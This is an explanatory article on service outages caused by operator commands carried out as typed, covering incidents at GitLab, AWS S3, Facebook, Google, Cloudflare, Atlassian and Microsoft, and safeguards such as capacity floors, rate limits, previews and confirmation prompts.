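# Infrastructure outages caused by operator commands carried out as given

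## When a system does exactly what its operator typed

Large online services run on thousands of computers, and somebody is changing them at almost every hour. Engineers take machines out for repair, delete old data, adjust settings and reroute traffic, mostly by typing commands or running scripts (stored lists of commands). An operator is a person, script or AI agent with the authority to make such changes to a running system. Most of this work goes unnoticed, but occasionally a single command takes down a whole service, even though no intruder has got in and no hardware has failed.

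Three such outages are well documented. On 31 January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, which hosts software projects, emptied the database directory on the wrong machine. Four weeks later an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, mistyped part of a command and removed too many servers from S3, a storage service that many other AWS services depend on. On 4 October 2021 a maintenance command at Facebook disconnected the company's data centres from one another and from the internet, taking down Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The companies published their own accounts in GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*, and two posts by Facebook (2021).

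The frequency of such outages is harder to establish. Google analysed its own outages from 2015 through 2018, and *Design for Recovery*, by Joyner, McCune and colleagues, reports that "a meaningful fraction", though not most, came from one person acting alone with no engineering or procedural safety check, but gives no percentage. Outside figures measure something broader. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025), a study of failure reports from 2020, found that configuration errors (wrong settings, whoever or whatever made them) were the most common cause that Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud gave for their outages. However, nearly 46 per cent of the events had no stated cause, and AWS explained so few of its outages that the researchers left it out. A 2024 engineering post by Meta, Facebook's parent company, has a section headed "Change is the Biggest Reason for Network Outages", based on four well-known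 examples. Mistaken changes are therefore a large source of outages, but nobody has published a good estimate of how many begin with one operator's command.

### What an operator works on

Production is the live system that users depend on, and staging is a copy for testing, where a mistake does much less harm. GitLab refilled its staging environment every 24 hours with a copy of the production database, removing the webhooks (automatic messages to outside services) so that a test could not trigger them by accident. Staging is made to resemble production because a test on a dissimilar system proves little, but the resemblance also makes it easier for a tired engineer to mistake one for the other. As one of its repairs, GitLab planned to change the text beside the cursor on every machine so that engineers could see more clearly which machine and environment they were in.

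S3 divided its work among subsystems, which are groups of servers (computers) with a common job. The index subsystem tracked where every stored object in a region was, and the placement subsystem found room for new objects. Without the index, customers could not read, list, store or delete anything. Losing an individual server matters far less, because AWS builds S3 on the assumption that some will always be failing. Its engineers remove and replace servers as part of normal maintenance, so they had a command for removing them.

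The control plane is the part of a system that configures and manages the rest. The term comes from network routers, in which one part sets the rules for moving packets of data and another part moves them. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* applies the distinction to cloud services. Creating a new storage area in S3 is a control-plane action, while fetching a file from it belongs to the data plane, which does the service's main work. Fetching a file involves only that file, but someone working on the control plane can change the machines behind every file in a region. Not all administrative work goes through a control plane. GitLab's engineer, for example, was working directly on the database machine.

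To do any of this, an operator needs a credential or token, a secret that proves identity and carries a set of permissions. Its scope is the set of resources and actions it allows. The chapter *The Evolution of Automation at Google* describes how Google narrowed that scope. Its older tools for running commands on distant machines required engineers to have root access, meaning unlimited rights, on many machines at once. Google replaced them with a service that accepted only particular requests, checked each against a list of permissions, and logged who made it, its parameters and its result. The right to install software on a machine no longer let an engineer read the logs of other programs there.

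The blast radius of a command or change is everything that stops working or is lost if it goes wrong. *30 sec sre blast radius*, a short note by Averdunk, an IBM engineer, gives nearly the same definition. Two incidents at Meta, formerly Facebook, show how much the blast radius can vary. In 2021 a maintenance command disconnected all of the company's data centres. *(Almost) Fail & Tell* (Lopreiato, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) describes a later incident in which engineers released a faulty version of the scheduler, the program that decides which jobs run on which machines, and it began stopping jobs that should have kept running. Because Meta releases changes in stages, the fault reached only one data centre. Engineers sent user traffic elsewhere, and most users noticed only a short interruption.

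### Faithful execution and three kinds of mismatch

Faithful execution means that the system does what the command specifies, whether or not the operator wanted that result. Operators routinely rely on this, and a tool without it would be useless for maintenance.

In the invented command "remove 5 servers from billing", the action is removal, and the arguments are the details the operator fills in, here the number and the name. The command also has a target, the machine or group of machines it acts on, which the text of a command does not always name. For example, a command typed into a window connected to a particular server acts on that server.

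At Amazon, an engineer following an established playbook (a written procedure) meant to remove a few servers from a subsystem that S3's billing process used, but entered one input incorrectly. The command removed a larger set of servers, including some that supported the index and placement subsystems. AWS has not published the command or said which input was wrong. Because the error was in the command itself, a colleague who knew what the engineer intended and read the command before it ran would have had a chance of spotting it.

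A GitLab engineer ran a deletion command on the wrong database server. The company had a primary server, which did all the work, and a secondary that held a standby copy. The copy had fallen out of sync, and rebuilding it meant first emptying the secondary's data directory. One of the engineers had already done that earlier in the evening, but when an engineer went to do it again, they ran the command on the primary. A colleague who proofread only the command might well have found nothing wrong, because the mistake was in where the engineer typed it.

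By Facebook's own account, its outage resulted from a command whose effect the operator did not foresee. *More details about the Oct. 4 Facebook outage*, the fuller of the company's two posts, describes a command intended to assess how much capacity was available on the backbone, the private network that links the data centres. The command took down every connection in that network. Nothing in the post suggests that anyone mistyped a value or chose the wrong machine. To catch the error in advance, somebody would have needed to know what the command would do.

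| Outage | Intention | Actual result | Duration | What was lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon S3, 28 February 2017 | Remove a small number of servers from a subsystem used in billing | Removed a larger set, which also supported the index and placement subsystems | About 4 hours 20 minutes | Use of S3 in one region, and parts of other AWS services; AWS mentions no lost data |
| GitLab.com, 31 January 2017 | Empty the database directory on the secondary server | Emptied it on the primary; about 300 GB gone before the engineer stopped it | About 18 hours | Some six hours of database changes: roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new accounts |
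| Facebook, 4 October 2021 | Assess spare capacity on the backbone network | Took down every backbone connection | About 6 hours | Use of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp; Facebook mentions no lost data |

Some of these figures are less certain than they look in a table. GitLab says in one place that the period of lost data ended at midnight and in another that it ended at 23:30. The Facebook outage lasted approximately six hours according to *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022), the abstract of a conference talk by a Meta engineer, but Meta elsewhere gives more than six. Martinho and Strickx measured the outage from outside, at the network company Cloudflare. In *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet*, they report that the name facebook.com stopped working at about 15:50 UTC and came back at 21:20, about five and a half hours later, and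 that they expected the services themselves to take longer.

Duration is also a poor measure of harm. GitLab's outage lasted longest but affected far fewer people than Facebook's. However, GitLab was the only one of the three companies to report permanent data loss.

### Where the label fits loosely

The Amazon and GitLab outages are the clearest cases of a system doing exactly what its operator typed. Amazon's tool had no adequate limit on how much it could remove, but AWS reports no malfunction in it. At GitLab, the command was to delete a directory, a simple operation that the machine performed.

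Facebook's 2021 outage is a doubtful example of a command carried out as given, partly because the company never published the command. Two days after the outage, Mark Tinka, a network engineer, guessed on a mailing list for people who run large networks that it was a harmless-looking command that ran a batch of smaller ones, and he suspected a bug in what those smaller commands did (Tinka, 2021, *Facebook post-mortems*). If he was right, the system did something the command did not specify. If the command was instead designed to move traffic off routers in order to measure the rest, the system worked as intended and the operator misjudged the consequences. The public evidence does not settle which happened.

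Later accounts added little. Meta has since described the event as a simultaneous "drain" of all its backbone routers. Draining is the normal way to move traffic off equipment before working on it, which suggests, but does not prove, that a legitimate operation was applied far too widely. According to an attendee's notes, *SREcon EMEA 2022* (2022), Richard's 2022 talk did not cover well why the routers drained. The notes do record that an engineer came forward during the outage to suggest that their own capacity check might be the cause. This bears on who or what issued the command, which Facebook's post leaves open and at least one news report attributed to an automated system.

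A second failure was a bug in Facebook's audit tool, which was supposed to stop commands like this one but let it through. When a journalist asked about the tool for Communications of the ACM's *What Caused the Facebook Outage?*, a company spokesman had nothing to add to the blog post. The outside experts in that article were less concerned with the bug than with the network's design. Fred Cohen, a security consultant, argued that no single act should have such consequences, and that a dangerous operation needs more than one safeguard because all tools have bugs. His charge of negligence goes further than the evidence, since he was judging from the same short post as everybody else, but his point about relying on one safeguard holds whichever account of the command is true.

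Whether a system carried out a command as given can depend on which layer of the system one examines, because a command can change as it passes from one layer to the next. *Help protect your datacenters with safety constraints* (Perot and Schulman, 2018) describes a Google engineer who tried to send one rack of machines for disk erasure. The rack belonged to Google's content delivery network, which stores copies of material close to users. A bug in the query that selected the machines sent every machine in that network instead. The erasing system wiped the machines on its list, but the list did not match what the engineer had specified. Users got slow responses, and the clean-up took two days of manual work.

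### Why authorisation did not help

AWS described the Amazon engineer as "authorized". GitLab's engineers were repairing a database they had the authority to repair, and Facebook's command was part of a routine maintenance job. Joyner and colleagues class mistakes like these as accidental errors, made by people with good intent, and distinguish them from malicious actions, which permission systems mainly exist to prevent. A permission check compares a credential with the requested action to determine whether someone may take it. It has no information about what that person intends, so it passes whether they typed the right number or the wrong one.

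Narrower credentials limit the damage an operator can do, but they don't prevent mistakes within their scope. If the Amazon engineer's credential had covered only the subsystem that needed work, the command might have failed when it reached other subsystems' servers, though AWS gives too little detail about its tool to be sure. The case for narrower credentials is weaker at GitLab, where the repair involved changing settings on the primary as well as rebuilding the secondary, so a credential broad enough for that evening's work would also have allowed the accident. Someone sets a credential's scope in advance for a whole job, so it can only approximate what the operator intends by a particular command.

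The speed of correct execution made matters worse. GitLab's engineer stopped the deletion a second or two after noticing the error, but about 300 GB was already gone. AWS concluded that its tool had removed too much capacity too quickly.

In 2017, nothing compared the command's likely result with a statement of an acceptable one, and at Facebook in 2021 the check that should have done so was broken. Software cannot tell what an operator intends, but engineers can specify in advance the results that nobody would ever want. Meta now does this for changes to its data-centre routing. It runs each change on an emulated copy of the network before the change goes live, and rejects it if, for example, traffic would circulate in a loop or machines could no longer reach one another. These rules capture only part of what an operator intends, but they would flag either fault however senior the engineer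 who submitted the change.

Such comparisons are one defence among several. Engineers can limit how much a single command may remove, as AWS did after its outage, and check a command's effects before it runs. They can contain the damage by dividing a system into parts that fail separately. After a failure, they need to be able to undo the change, regain access to equipment the command may have cut off, and investigate why the command seemed reasonable at the time. All of this also applies when the operator is an AI agent, a system built on an AI model that issues commands itself while pursuing a task, because an agent with valid credentials passes the same permission checks as an engineer.

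## Limiting how much a command can remove: the Amazon S3 outage of 2017

On the morning of 28 February 2017, Amazon's S3 team was investigating why the storage service's billing system was running slowly. At 9:37 Pacific time, an engineer entered the wrong input to a server-removal command, and it removed servers from S3's index and placement subsystems in Northern Virginia, one of AWS's geographic regions.

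AWS designs S3's subsystems to lose a significant part of their capacity with little or no effect on customers. This command removed so much capacity that both subsystems needed a full restart, and S3 could not answer requests during the restarts. AWS does not explain why the loss made a restart necessary. The harm did not grow in proportion to the number of servers removed, because customers would have noticed very little up to some point but lost the service for hours beyond it.

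The index subsystem had to come back first, because the placement subsystem cannot work properly without it.

| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:37 | The engineer runs the command |
| 11:37 | AWS becomes able to update individual services on its public status page |
| 12:26 | The index subsystem has enough capacity to begin handling requests to read, list and delete objects |
| 13:18 | The index subsystem recovers fully |
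| 13:54 | The placement subsystem recovers, customers can store new objects again, and S3 is back to normal |

The restart took longer than AWS expected. S3 had grown a great deal, and nobody had completely restarted either subsystem in the larger regions for many years. Engineers also had to check the integrity of the metadata, the records that describe and locate every stored object. Among other changes, AWS brought forward its plan to split the index subsystem into cells, smaller independent partitions that engineers can restart and test separately.

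Outside measurements broadly agree with AWS's times. ThousandEyes (2017), a network monitoring company, found that S3 in the region was completely unavailable from 9:40 to 12:36. That is ten minutes past AWS's time for the first partial recovery, but the recovering subsystem may have handled few requests at first. The outage also affected services that users would not have associated with Amazon. Quora, Coursera and Medium all had trouble, and *Here's Why Amazon's Cloud Suffered a Meltdown This Week* (King, 2017) adds Slack and Trello. It calls the wrong input a typo, which is slightly more specific than AWS's wording. AWS customers could not reliably start new virtual machines, and some AWS services had built up backlogs that took more time to clear.

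For two hours, AWS staff could not mark individual services as failing on the status page because the console they used to update it depended on S3. They posted on Twitter and in a banner on the page instead. AWS has since changed the console to run across several regions.

### The floor and the rate limit

AWS added two safeguards to the removal tool: a capacity floor, which keeps the tool from reducing the number of working servers below a set minimum, and a rate limit, which caps how much it can remove in a given time. AWS has not published the minimums or the new speed.

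To apply a floor, the tool counts the servers now working in a subsystem (N), looks up the minimum that the subsystem needs (M), and works out how many of its servers the command would remove (n). It goes ahead only if

N − n ≥ M

The tool has to repeat this test for every subsystem that would lose servers, including any that the command does not name. At S3, a minimum capacity for the billing subsystem alone might have let the command through. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter on writing up incidents, includes among its example fixes a simpler rule that no single operation may affect servers in more than one class.

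A rate limit deals with a mistake that has already started. If the tool removes r servers a minute, and somebody needs t minutes to notice the mistake and stop it, the subsystem stays above its minimum as long as

r × t < N − M

In a hypothetical subsystem with 1,000 working servers and a minimum of 800, an engineer means to remove 40 servers but types 400. A tool that enforces the minimum rejects the command, because only 600 servers would remain. A tool that doesn't enforce the minimum but removes only 10 servers a minute would take 20 minutes to reach it. If somebody stopped the removal after 12 minutes, 880 servers would remain.

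Each limit catches mistakes that the other misses. Had the engineer typed 140 instead of 40, the floor would have let the command through, since 860 servers would remain, and only the rate limit would have given anyone a chance to interrupt it. But a rate limit helps little if nobody is watching. In an outage at Cloudflare in February 2026 (described below), an engineer stopped a mistaken series of deletions 50 minutes after it began. With the same delay, the hypothetical removal of 400 servers would have finished ten minutes before anyone intervened. To stay above the minimum during that delay, the tool would have had to remove fewer than 4 servers a minute.

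Some limits in use are much stricter. Perot and Schulman cite a rule at Google that lets automation retire at most 1 per cent of a data centre's load balancers (machines that spread incoming traffic over servers) in an hour. At that pace a mistake would take 20 hours to use up a margin of 20 per cent, so a team could discover in the morning what had gone wrong overnight. Engineers can also notice a mistake sooner by adding an alert, another of Google's model repairs, that fires when a team has lost more than a set share of its machines.

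Both formulas depend on counting correctly. If two engineers each ask to remove 150 servers from the invented subsystem at the same time, and the tool tests both requests against 1,000, each request passes and 700 servers remain. The tool therefore has to count each removal as soon as it approves the request. A script that removes one server at a time, 400 times, would also get past any limit that applied to each command separately. Google's limits avoid this by counting all activity in a group of machines over a period, regardless of who or what requested it.

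### Floors in current software

Kubernetes, open-source software for running programs across many machines, has a form of capacity floor called a pod disruption budget. A pod is roughly one running copy of a program. The program's owner sets either how many pods must stay available or how many may be unavailable. If a program should have five pods and the budget requires four, an administrator can evict one pod but not two at a time.

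The Kubernetes documentation page *Disruptions* describes a case with three pods on three nodes and a budget that requires at least two pods to be available. An administrator drains the first node (clears the pods off it) to update it, and Kubernetes starts a replacement pod on the second. If the administrator tries to drain the second node before the replacement is ready, the command waits, because only two pods are available. In this case the budget also limits how fast pods can be removed, since each eviction has to wait until the previous pod's replacement is ready.

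Later in the same example, the administrator drains the second node when it holds two of the three available pods. Kubernetes evicts one and refuses to evict the other. Partial eviction is sensible for maintenance, where the administrator wants every pod to move eventually, but it would be a poor way to handle a mistaken command. In the hypothetical removal of 400 servers, it would remove 200, five times as many as the engineer intended, and leave exactly 800, with none to spare for ordinary failures. Refusing the whole command at the start would keep all 1,000 running and give the engineer a reason to check the command.

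Kubernetes also handles simultaneous requests. Its reference documentation for budgets describes a list of pods whose eviction the system has approved but not yet counted in its totals.

The main gap is that a budget applies only to requests made through the Eviction API. An operator who deletes pods directly, or deletes the object that manages them, bypasses it. Budgets also do not limit rolling updates, in which Kubernetes replaces a program's pods with a new version in stages. According to the Kubernetes documentation, budgets cannot prevent some disruptions, such as an administrator deleting a virtual machine by mistake, which is close to what happened at S3. Such a loss counts against the budget, so Kubernetes may block further evictions afterwards.

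Autoscaling groups have a similar weakness. These are sets of servers that a cloud provider enlarges and shrinks automatically as demand changes, within a minimum and a maximum that the customer sets. In Amazon's version, the minimum limits only automatic shrinking. If an operator shuts down the group's servers directly, Amazon carries out the command and then starts replacements, which shortens the outage. Anyone with permission to edit the group can also lower the minimum.

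AWS's recovery controller enforces a different kind of minimum. Its customers use on-off switches, called routing controls, to send traffic to one region or another, and an operator who turned them all off would leave that traffic with no region to go to. AWS's *Creating safety rules for routing control* describes an assertion rule, which can require at least one switch in a set to stay on, and a gating rule, which uses a master switch to control whether anyone may change the others. Because the assertion rule counts switches and not servers, the last region left on may have too few servers to carry all the traffic.

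Perot and Schulman's approach was to protect tools through one central service instead of one by one. Google built the service so that its automation sends it the name of a machine and the intended action before acting, and the service returns yes or no with a reason. The service enforces conditions as well as rate limits. For example, automation may reboot a machine only if no virtual machines are running on it, and it may not disturb Google Web Search if the engineer on call for Search has recently received an alert. Another rule stops upgrades to network switches if recent upgrades have broken switches. This kind of rule doesn't need a well-chosen minimum because it responds to damage that has already happened. Perot and Schulman report that the service has existed since 2009 and has prevented many outages, but they give no count. The protection also depends on every tool using the service,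 and a mistake in the service's own settings could affect all of them, so Google tests the settings and releases changes to them gradually.

### Stale minimums, urgent repairs and overrides

A minimum is correct only for the conditions it was chosen for. Suppose the invented subsystem needed 800 servers when its engineers set the minimum, and traffic has since grown by 15 per cent. It now needs 920, but the tool will still approve removals down to 800. This is a realistic worry because several years of growth had already made S3's restart slower than its engineers expected. A percentage adapts to growth better than a fixed number does. Kubernetes accepts percentages, which it calculates from the number of pods that a program is supposed to have. However, an operator who types 5 instead of 50 as that number also lowers the minimum.

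The rules that select machines can also go out of date. Google once used dedicated network switches as load balancers for all traffic entering its data centres, and it had a script that sent retired switches to be decommissioned. When the data behind the script changed, the script began to identify every load balancer as retired. Perot and Schulman attribute the escape to luck, because the load balancers kept working only as the decommissioning had not taken effect on the machines themselves.

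Limits can also hinder repairs. If a security flaw has compromised 300 of the 1,000 invented servers, the floor will prevent engineers from removing them together, because only 700 would remain. The engineers must add 100 replacements first, bypass the floor, or leave some compromised machines running. Kubernetes has a milder version of this problem. By default, a program whose pods are already unhealthy can block the draining of a node, because its budget has no room left. The documentation recommends a setting that allows unhealthy pods to be evicted anyway. A budget that allows no unavailable pods blocks every eviction, including those an administrator needs for a security update.

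So most limits come with an override. AWS's recovery controller lets an operator list particular safety rules to ignore when changing a switch. AWS's *Overriding safety rules to reroute traffic* gives the example of someone who must move traffic quickly after a disaster and is unexpectedly blocked by a rule. Google allows overrides for purposes such as releasing an urgent security fix faster than usual, but it limits each one to a particular machine or kind of action and makes it expire after a limited time.

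The expiry matters because an engineer who switches off a limit for an emergency may forget to switch it back on, leaving no limit on the next mistake. The expiry does not stop a mistaken command that the operator firmly believes is right. AWS's engineer presumably expected the command to remove a few servers, and a refusal that can be overridden helps only if the operator stops to ask why the tool refused.

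### When an empty selection means everything

Many commands act on everything that matches a filter, such as every machine in a certain rack. If the filter is empty, the software has to treat it as matching either nothing or everything. In the second case, a command meant for a few machines acts on all of them.

Google accidentally erased its content delivery network through the automation it used to retire racks of machines. The network's machines were in small racks, called satellites, in other companies' data centres. According to Google, the automation requested a list of the active machines in the rack being retired, then passed that list as a filter to another program. That program started with every satellite machine in the world and sent only those matching the filter for disk erasure.

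For one rack, the erasure worked but a later step failed. When the process ran again, the rack had no active machines left, so the list of machines to erase was empty. The program treated an empty list as "no filter", and within minutes the automation had erased the disks of all the satellite machines worldwide.

Google's *Emergency Response*, a chapter of its book on site reliability engineering, describes how the on-call engineers first saw one small site go down and moved its traffic elsewhere, as they normally would. When alerts then arrived from sites around the world, they disabled all of the team's automation. Within an hour they had moved all the traffic to larger installations, which Google managed differently and the fault had not affected, so users kept their service.

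Reinstalling the machines took much longer than erasing them. The reinstallation system could not set up thousands of machines at once, partly because a fault limited each of its workers to two tasks, and Google's engineers completed much of the work manually. This is a reason to base a rate limit on recovery time as well as detection time. If a tool can erase in minutes machines that take days to reinstall, even a short delay in stopping it can make recovery much longer.

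Google's accounts agree on the empty list but differ on some details. *Postmortem Culture* describes the second run as an attempt to debug the failure, whereas *Emergency Response* describes two consecutive requests during routine testing of the automation. *Postmortem Culture* gives two days for reinstalling the machines, whereas *Emergency Response* gives three days for most of the capacity and a month or two for the rest.

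Any floor above zero would have blocked the second run. Google blames both the bug and insufficient rate limits, and afterwards spent several weeks adding checks and making the process idempotent, so that running it twice has the same effect as running it once. Three years later a similar fault drained a number of satellites, and the company reports that the earlier repairs had dramatically reduced the extent and speed of the damage. This is evidence that such limits work, but it is a single case and Google gives no figures.

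The same reasoning error can occur without a filter. Google had configured a storage cluster holding several petabytes (millions of gigabytes) to leave the first disk of each machine unused, which made the machines respond faster. A year later, some automation took an unused first disk as proof that a machine had no storage configured and was safe to wipe. It wiped the entire cluster. Google had other live copies of the data, and in its account of the incident it warns against relying on implicit signals of safety.

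Cloudflare's outage of 20 February 2026 shows that the fault can remain even when engineers try to set the filter properly. Some of Cloudflare's customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses, known as prefixes. Cloudflare announces these prefixes to other networks so that traffic for them comes to Cloudflare. If it withdraws an announcement, the customer's service becomes unreachable. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, explain that staff had been removing prefixes by hand when customers asked. As part of a programme to replace risky manual changes, engineers wrote a task to regularly find and delete prefixes awaiting removal.

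The task requested prefixes from a server and included the label "pending_delete" but gave it no value. Because the value was empty, the server's code skipped the part that would have returned only the prefixes awaiting deletion, and returned all of them. The task then began deleting every prefix on the list, along with the settings that connected each one to Cloudflare's products.

Hochstein (2026), in *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage*, first took this for a request with no filter, a fault he had seen several times in his career. On a closer reading, he found that the programmer had meant to set a filter but had apparently misunderstood the format the server expected. A reviewer who checked only that the request contained a filter would have missed the mistake.

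Cloudflare's tests also missed the fault. Its engineers had tested the process customers use to remove prefixes themselves, but not a task deleting prefixes on its own, and the mock data in their staging environment was not realistic enough to expose the problem. Cloudflare released the code to production 15 days after it entered the codebase.

The task started at 17:56 UTC, and an engineer stopped it at 18:46. By then it had withdrawn about 1,100 of the 4,306 customer prefixes, or roughly 22 a minute. At that pace it would have withdrawn the rest in a little under two and a half hours. The gradual pace reduced the damage, but Cloudflare had not yet built a limit that would automatically stop a mass withdrawal.

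Laravel (2026), a company that hosts software for others, first detected connection failures at 18:42, four minutes before the engineer stopped the task, and says its monitoring caught the problem within minutes. If faster detection had led Cloudflare to stop the task a quarter of an hour sooner, Laravel would probably have avoided the outage. Instead, its hosting service was unreachable for about three and a quarter hours, although its servers and databases ran normally throughout.

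Recovery depended on how much the task had deleted. At 19:19 Cloudflare told customers that they could announce their prefixes again through its dashboard, but when Laravel tried at about 19:40, it found its prefixes locked. Cloudflare restored about 800 prefixes at around 20:20. The remaining 300 or so had lost their settings on Cloudflare's servers, and engineers had to resend them to every machine in its global network, finishing at 23:03. Tuber and Trumic give the incident's length as 6 hours 7 minutes, but their timeline runs from 17:56 to 23:03, which is an hour less.

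Cloudflare plans to make the format of such requests stricter so that software can reject malformed ones. It also plans a circuit breaker that halts changes when the system is withdrawing prefixes too quickly or too widely. A breaker set to trip at a hypothetical threshold of 1 per cent of customer prefixes would have stopped this task after about two minutes. Unlike the stricter format, the breaker would also work against unforeseen faults.

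An empty selection has no single safe meaning, as Kubernetes' rules show. In a disruption budget, an empty selector covers every pod in the namespace (a named division of the system), which errs on the side of protecting too much. A null selector, meaning one the owner never set, covers none, so a budget can exist and protect nothing. The command that deletes disruption budgets in bulk also takes a selector, and according to Kubernetes, leaving it out selects everything. An operator who forgets it could delete all the disruption budgets in a namespace with one command.

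Commands that delete or remove resources are safer if they treat an empty filter as an error and require the operator to write "all" explicitly. They still need a floor on remaining capacity, because a filter can be badly wrong without being empty. If the system cannot tell whether a removal would breach the floor, it should refuse the command. Kubernetes does this with its disruption budgets, allowing no evictions when it cannot work out how many a budget permits.

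## Checking a command before it runs: previews, confirmation prompts and second reviewers

Limits on quantity only catch commands that are too large, but a mistaken command can be the size its operator intended. On 5 April 2022 Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking program Jira, ran a script to remove an outdated app from its customers' sites, each of which holds all the products one customer uses. The script processed all 883 sites on its list, but it deleted the sites instead of the app. Atlassian (2022) reported in its post-incident review that 775 customers lost access to their products, some for up to 14 days.

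To catch such a mistake in advance, someone has to compare what the command will do with what the operator wants. One way is a dry run, which previews a command's changes without making them. Another is a confirmation gate, which requires the operator to answer a yes/no question, get a colleague's approval or pass some similar step before the command takes effect.

The table lists the common checks roughly in order of how hard each is for a mistaken operator to get past. It shows how each applies to the kinds of mistake behind the outages at Amazon (a wrong argument), GitLab (a wrong target) and Facebook (an effect the operator did not foresee). The entries are based on reasoning about how each check works, not on measured catch rates.

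| Check | Wrong argument | Wrong target | Unforeseen effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry run | Yes, if the operator reads the list | Only if the preview names the machine or environment | Direct changes only |
| Yes/no prompt | Rarely | Rarely | No |
| Typing the resource's name | Only if the name is the wrong argument | Yes, if the operator cannot simply copy the name | No |
| Enforced delay | If someone looks during the wait | If someone looks during the wait | Rarely |
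| Automatic rule check | Values of the wrong type or outside a set range | Targets on a protected list | Only effects that somebody has already written a rule for |
| Simulation | If the simulated result is plainly bad | If the simulated result is plainly bad | Yes, as far as the model matches the real system |
| Second reviewer | If the reviewer compares the values with the original request | If the reviewer can see where the command will run | If the reviewer knows the system better than the operator |

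### Previews, prompts and delays

A dry run is most useful for catching a wrong argument. In the earlier hypothetical, where an engineer types 400 instead of 40, the preview would list 400 servers. In the S3 outage, it would have listed servers that supported the index and placement subsystems, which the engineer did not intend to touch. AWS does not say whether its tool offered a preview. Even when a tool has one, the operator has to choose to run it and read the result.

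Previews are weaker against a wrong target, because the list of affected items can look right. At GitLab, a healthy copy of the database would have had much the same file names on either server. A useful preview would have shown the machine's name and the amount of data. The engineers had already emptied the intended directory once that evening, so hundreds of gigabytes should have looked odd.

Previews also go out of date. When Google accidentally erased its satellite machines, a preview made before the automation's first run would have been accurate but would not have shown what the second run would do. A safer tool saves the list the operator has seen and acts only on those items.

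A yes/no prompt pauses a command only until the operator presses a key. It helps with slips, such as hitting Enter too soon. It does little for an operator with a mistaken belief, who will confirm the command for the same reason they entered it. If a prompt had asked GitLab's engineer to confirm the deletion, the engineer would presumably have said yes.

Making the operator type the resource's name is a better test because the tool can check which resource the operator believes they are acting on against the facts. GitLab's engineer would have typed the name of the secondary, and a tool running on the primary would have refused. This works only if the name comes from the operator's memory or from the work order. If the prompt displays the name, a hurried operator can copy it without thinking about which machine it belongs to. The test also fails when the name came from a bad list, as Atlassian's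 identifiers did.

An operator can also get the target wrong by leaving it out. On 21 March 2025, Cloudflare engineers were replacing the credentials that R2, the company's object storage service, uses to reach its storage machines. Jones (2025), in *Cloudflare incident on March 21, 2025*, reports that they deployed the new credentials to the wrong place. For 1 hour and 7 minutes, all writes to R2 and about 35 per cent of reads failed. According to the Chinese edition of the post (Cloudflare, 2025), the engineers omitted the argument naming the environment, so the command went to a default environment instead of production.

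Cloudflare's procedure had engineers remove the old credentials before checking the dashboards to verify the switch to the new ones. Two small changes would have helped. The tool could have rejected any command that did not name an environment, and the engineers could have confirmed that production was using the new credentials while the old ones still worked.

An enforced delay holds a command for a set time so that someone can cancel it, but this only helps if someone has a reason to look. In a separate accident at Cloudflare, in February 2025, a command that switched off all of R2 took one to two minutes to take effect, but the first warning signs appeared only once the service had begun to fail. During a delay, Atlassian's sites would have looked normal and customers would have had no cause to complain. A delay is therefore more useful if the tool also notifies the owners of the affected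 resources of the pending command. Atlassian (2022) announced in a November progress update that it had reduced the number of services able to carry out deletions and was planning a control called "Site Delayed Deletion".

Delays do more harm when the command is urgent. The Cloudflare order in February was a response to a report of a phishing site, and every hour of waiting would have exposed more people to the theft of passwords or other private information.

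### Why people stop reading prompts

Operators see most confirmation prompts when nothing is wrong. Suppose an engineer confirms 40 commands a day, and one command in 2,000 is a mistake. The engineer will encounter a mistaken command about once every 50 working days, after correctly answering yes to roughly 2,000 prompts in a row.

Researchers have used computer security warnings to study how this kind of repetition affects attention. People respond less to something they see again and again, an effect known as habituation.

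*From Warning to Wallpaper* compared conventional warnings with polymorphic ones, which keep changing their appearance. In the first experiment, 25 people viewed warnings in an fMRI scanner, and brain regions related to attention habituated significantly less to the polymorphic warnings. In the second, 80 people used their own computers in a realistic setting and saw the four designs that had best resisted habituation. The researchers took mouse cursor movements as a sign of attention and again found less habituation to the polymorphic warnings.

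What matters to an operator is whether people act on a warning, and brain activity and cursor movements measure that only indirectly. *Tuning out security warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) provides more direct evidence. Alongside a brain-scanning and eye-tracking study, it reports a field experiment with permission warnings, which tell people what access a piece of software is requesting. People's adherence to the warnings fell substantially over three weeks, but it fell much more slowly, and was still high at the end, among those whose warnings kept changing in appearance.

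Habituation can also spread from one kind of message to another. *The Fog of Warnings* reports two field experiments and one fMRI experiment in which people who had grown used to ordinary notifications also responded less to security warnings. This can happen even when people can consciously tell the two apart. The effect was weaker for warnings that looked different from notifications or required a different kind of response. A prompt about deleting a database is therefore likely to get less attention if it resembles the prompt about saving a file.

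These experiments support typed names over yes/no prompts only indirectly, because their participants were responding to security warnings. Engineers who know that a mistake could take down a service may pay closer attention, but they may also see far more prompts. The experiments measured attention and adherence to warnings, not the proportion of mistaken commands that a prompt would stop. Inattention is likely to be worse among people who approve an AI agent's actions one by one, because an agent can issue many more commands in a day than a person can.

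### Rules and simulations

An automatic rule check compares a command with conditions that engineers have set in advance. It checks the two-thousandth command as strictly as the first, but it can catch only the dangers that someone anticipated.

On 25 January 2023 a Microsoft network engineer in Madrid was adding capacity to the company's wide-area network, which links its data centres to one another and to the internet. One of the engineer's commands purged a database that routers use to work out paths through the network. On routers from two manufacturers, the command affects only the router that receives it, but on routers from a third, it makes every connected router rebuild its database. The Madrid router came from the third manufacturer, so routers throughout Microsoft's global network began recalculating their connections. Microsoft's review appears in *Service Disruption in all regions*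 (2023), on the status page of a customer, the software company LeanIX. ITPro Today's *A Deep Dive into the Recent Microsoft Cloud Services Outage* quotes the same passages.

Microsoft's rule check was a central system that had to approve every command on every router and held a list of blocked commands with global impact. When staff evaluated the risky commands for this model of router, they missed that this one acted globally by default, so it was not on the list. Such a list lets through any command that nobody has recognised as dangerous. An allowed list is stricter because it stops any command that nobody has examined, but it might not have helped here, since staff who had missed the global effect could have put the command on that list too.

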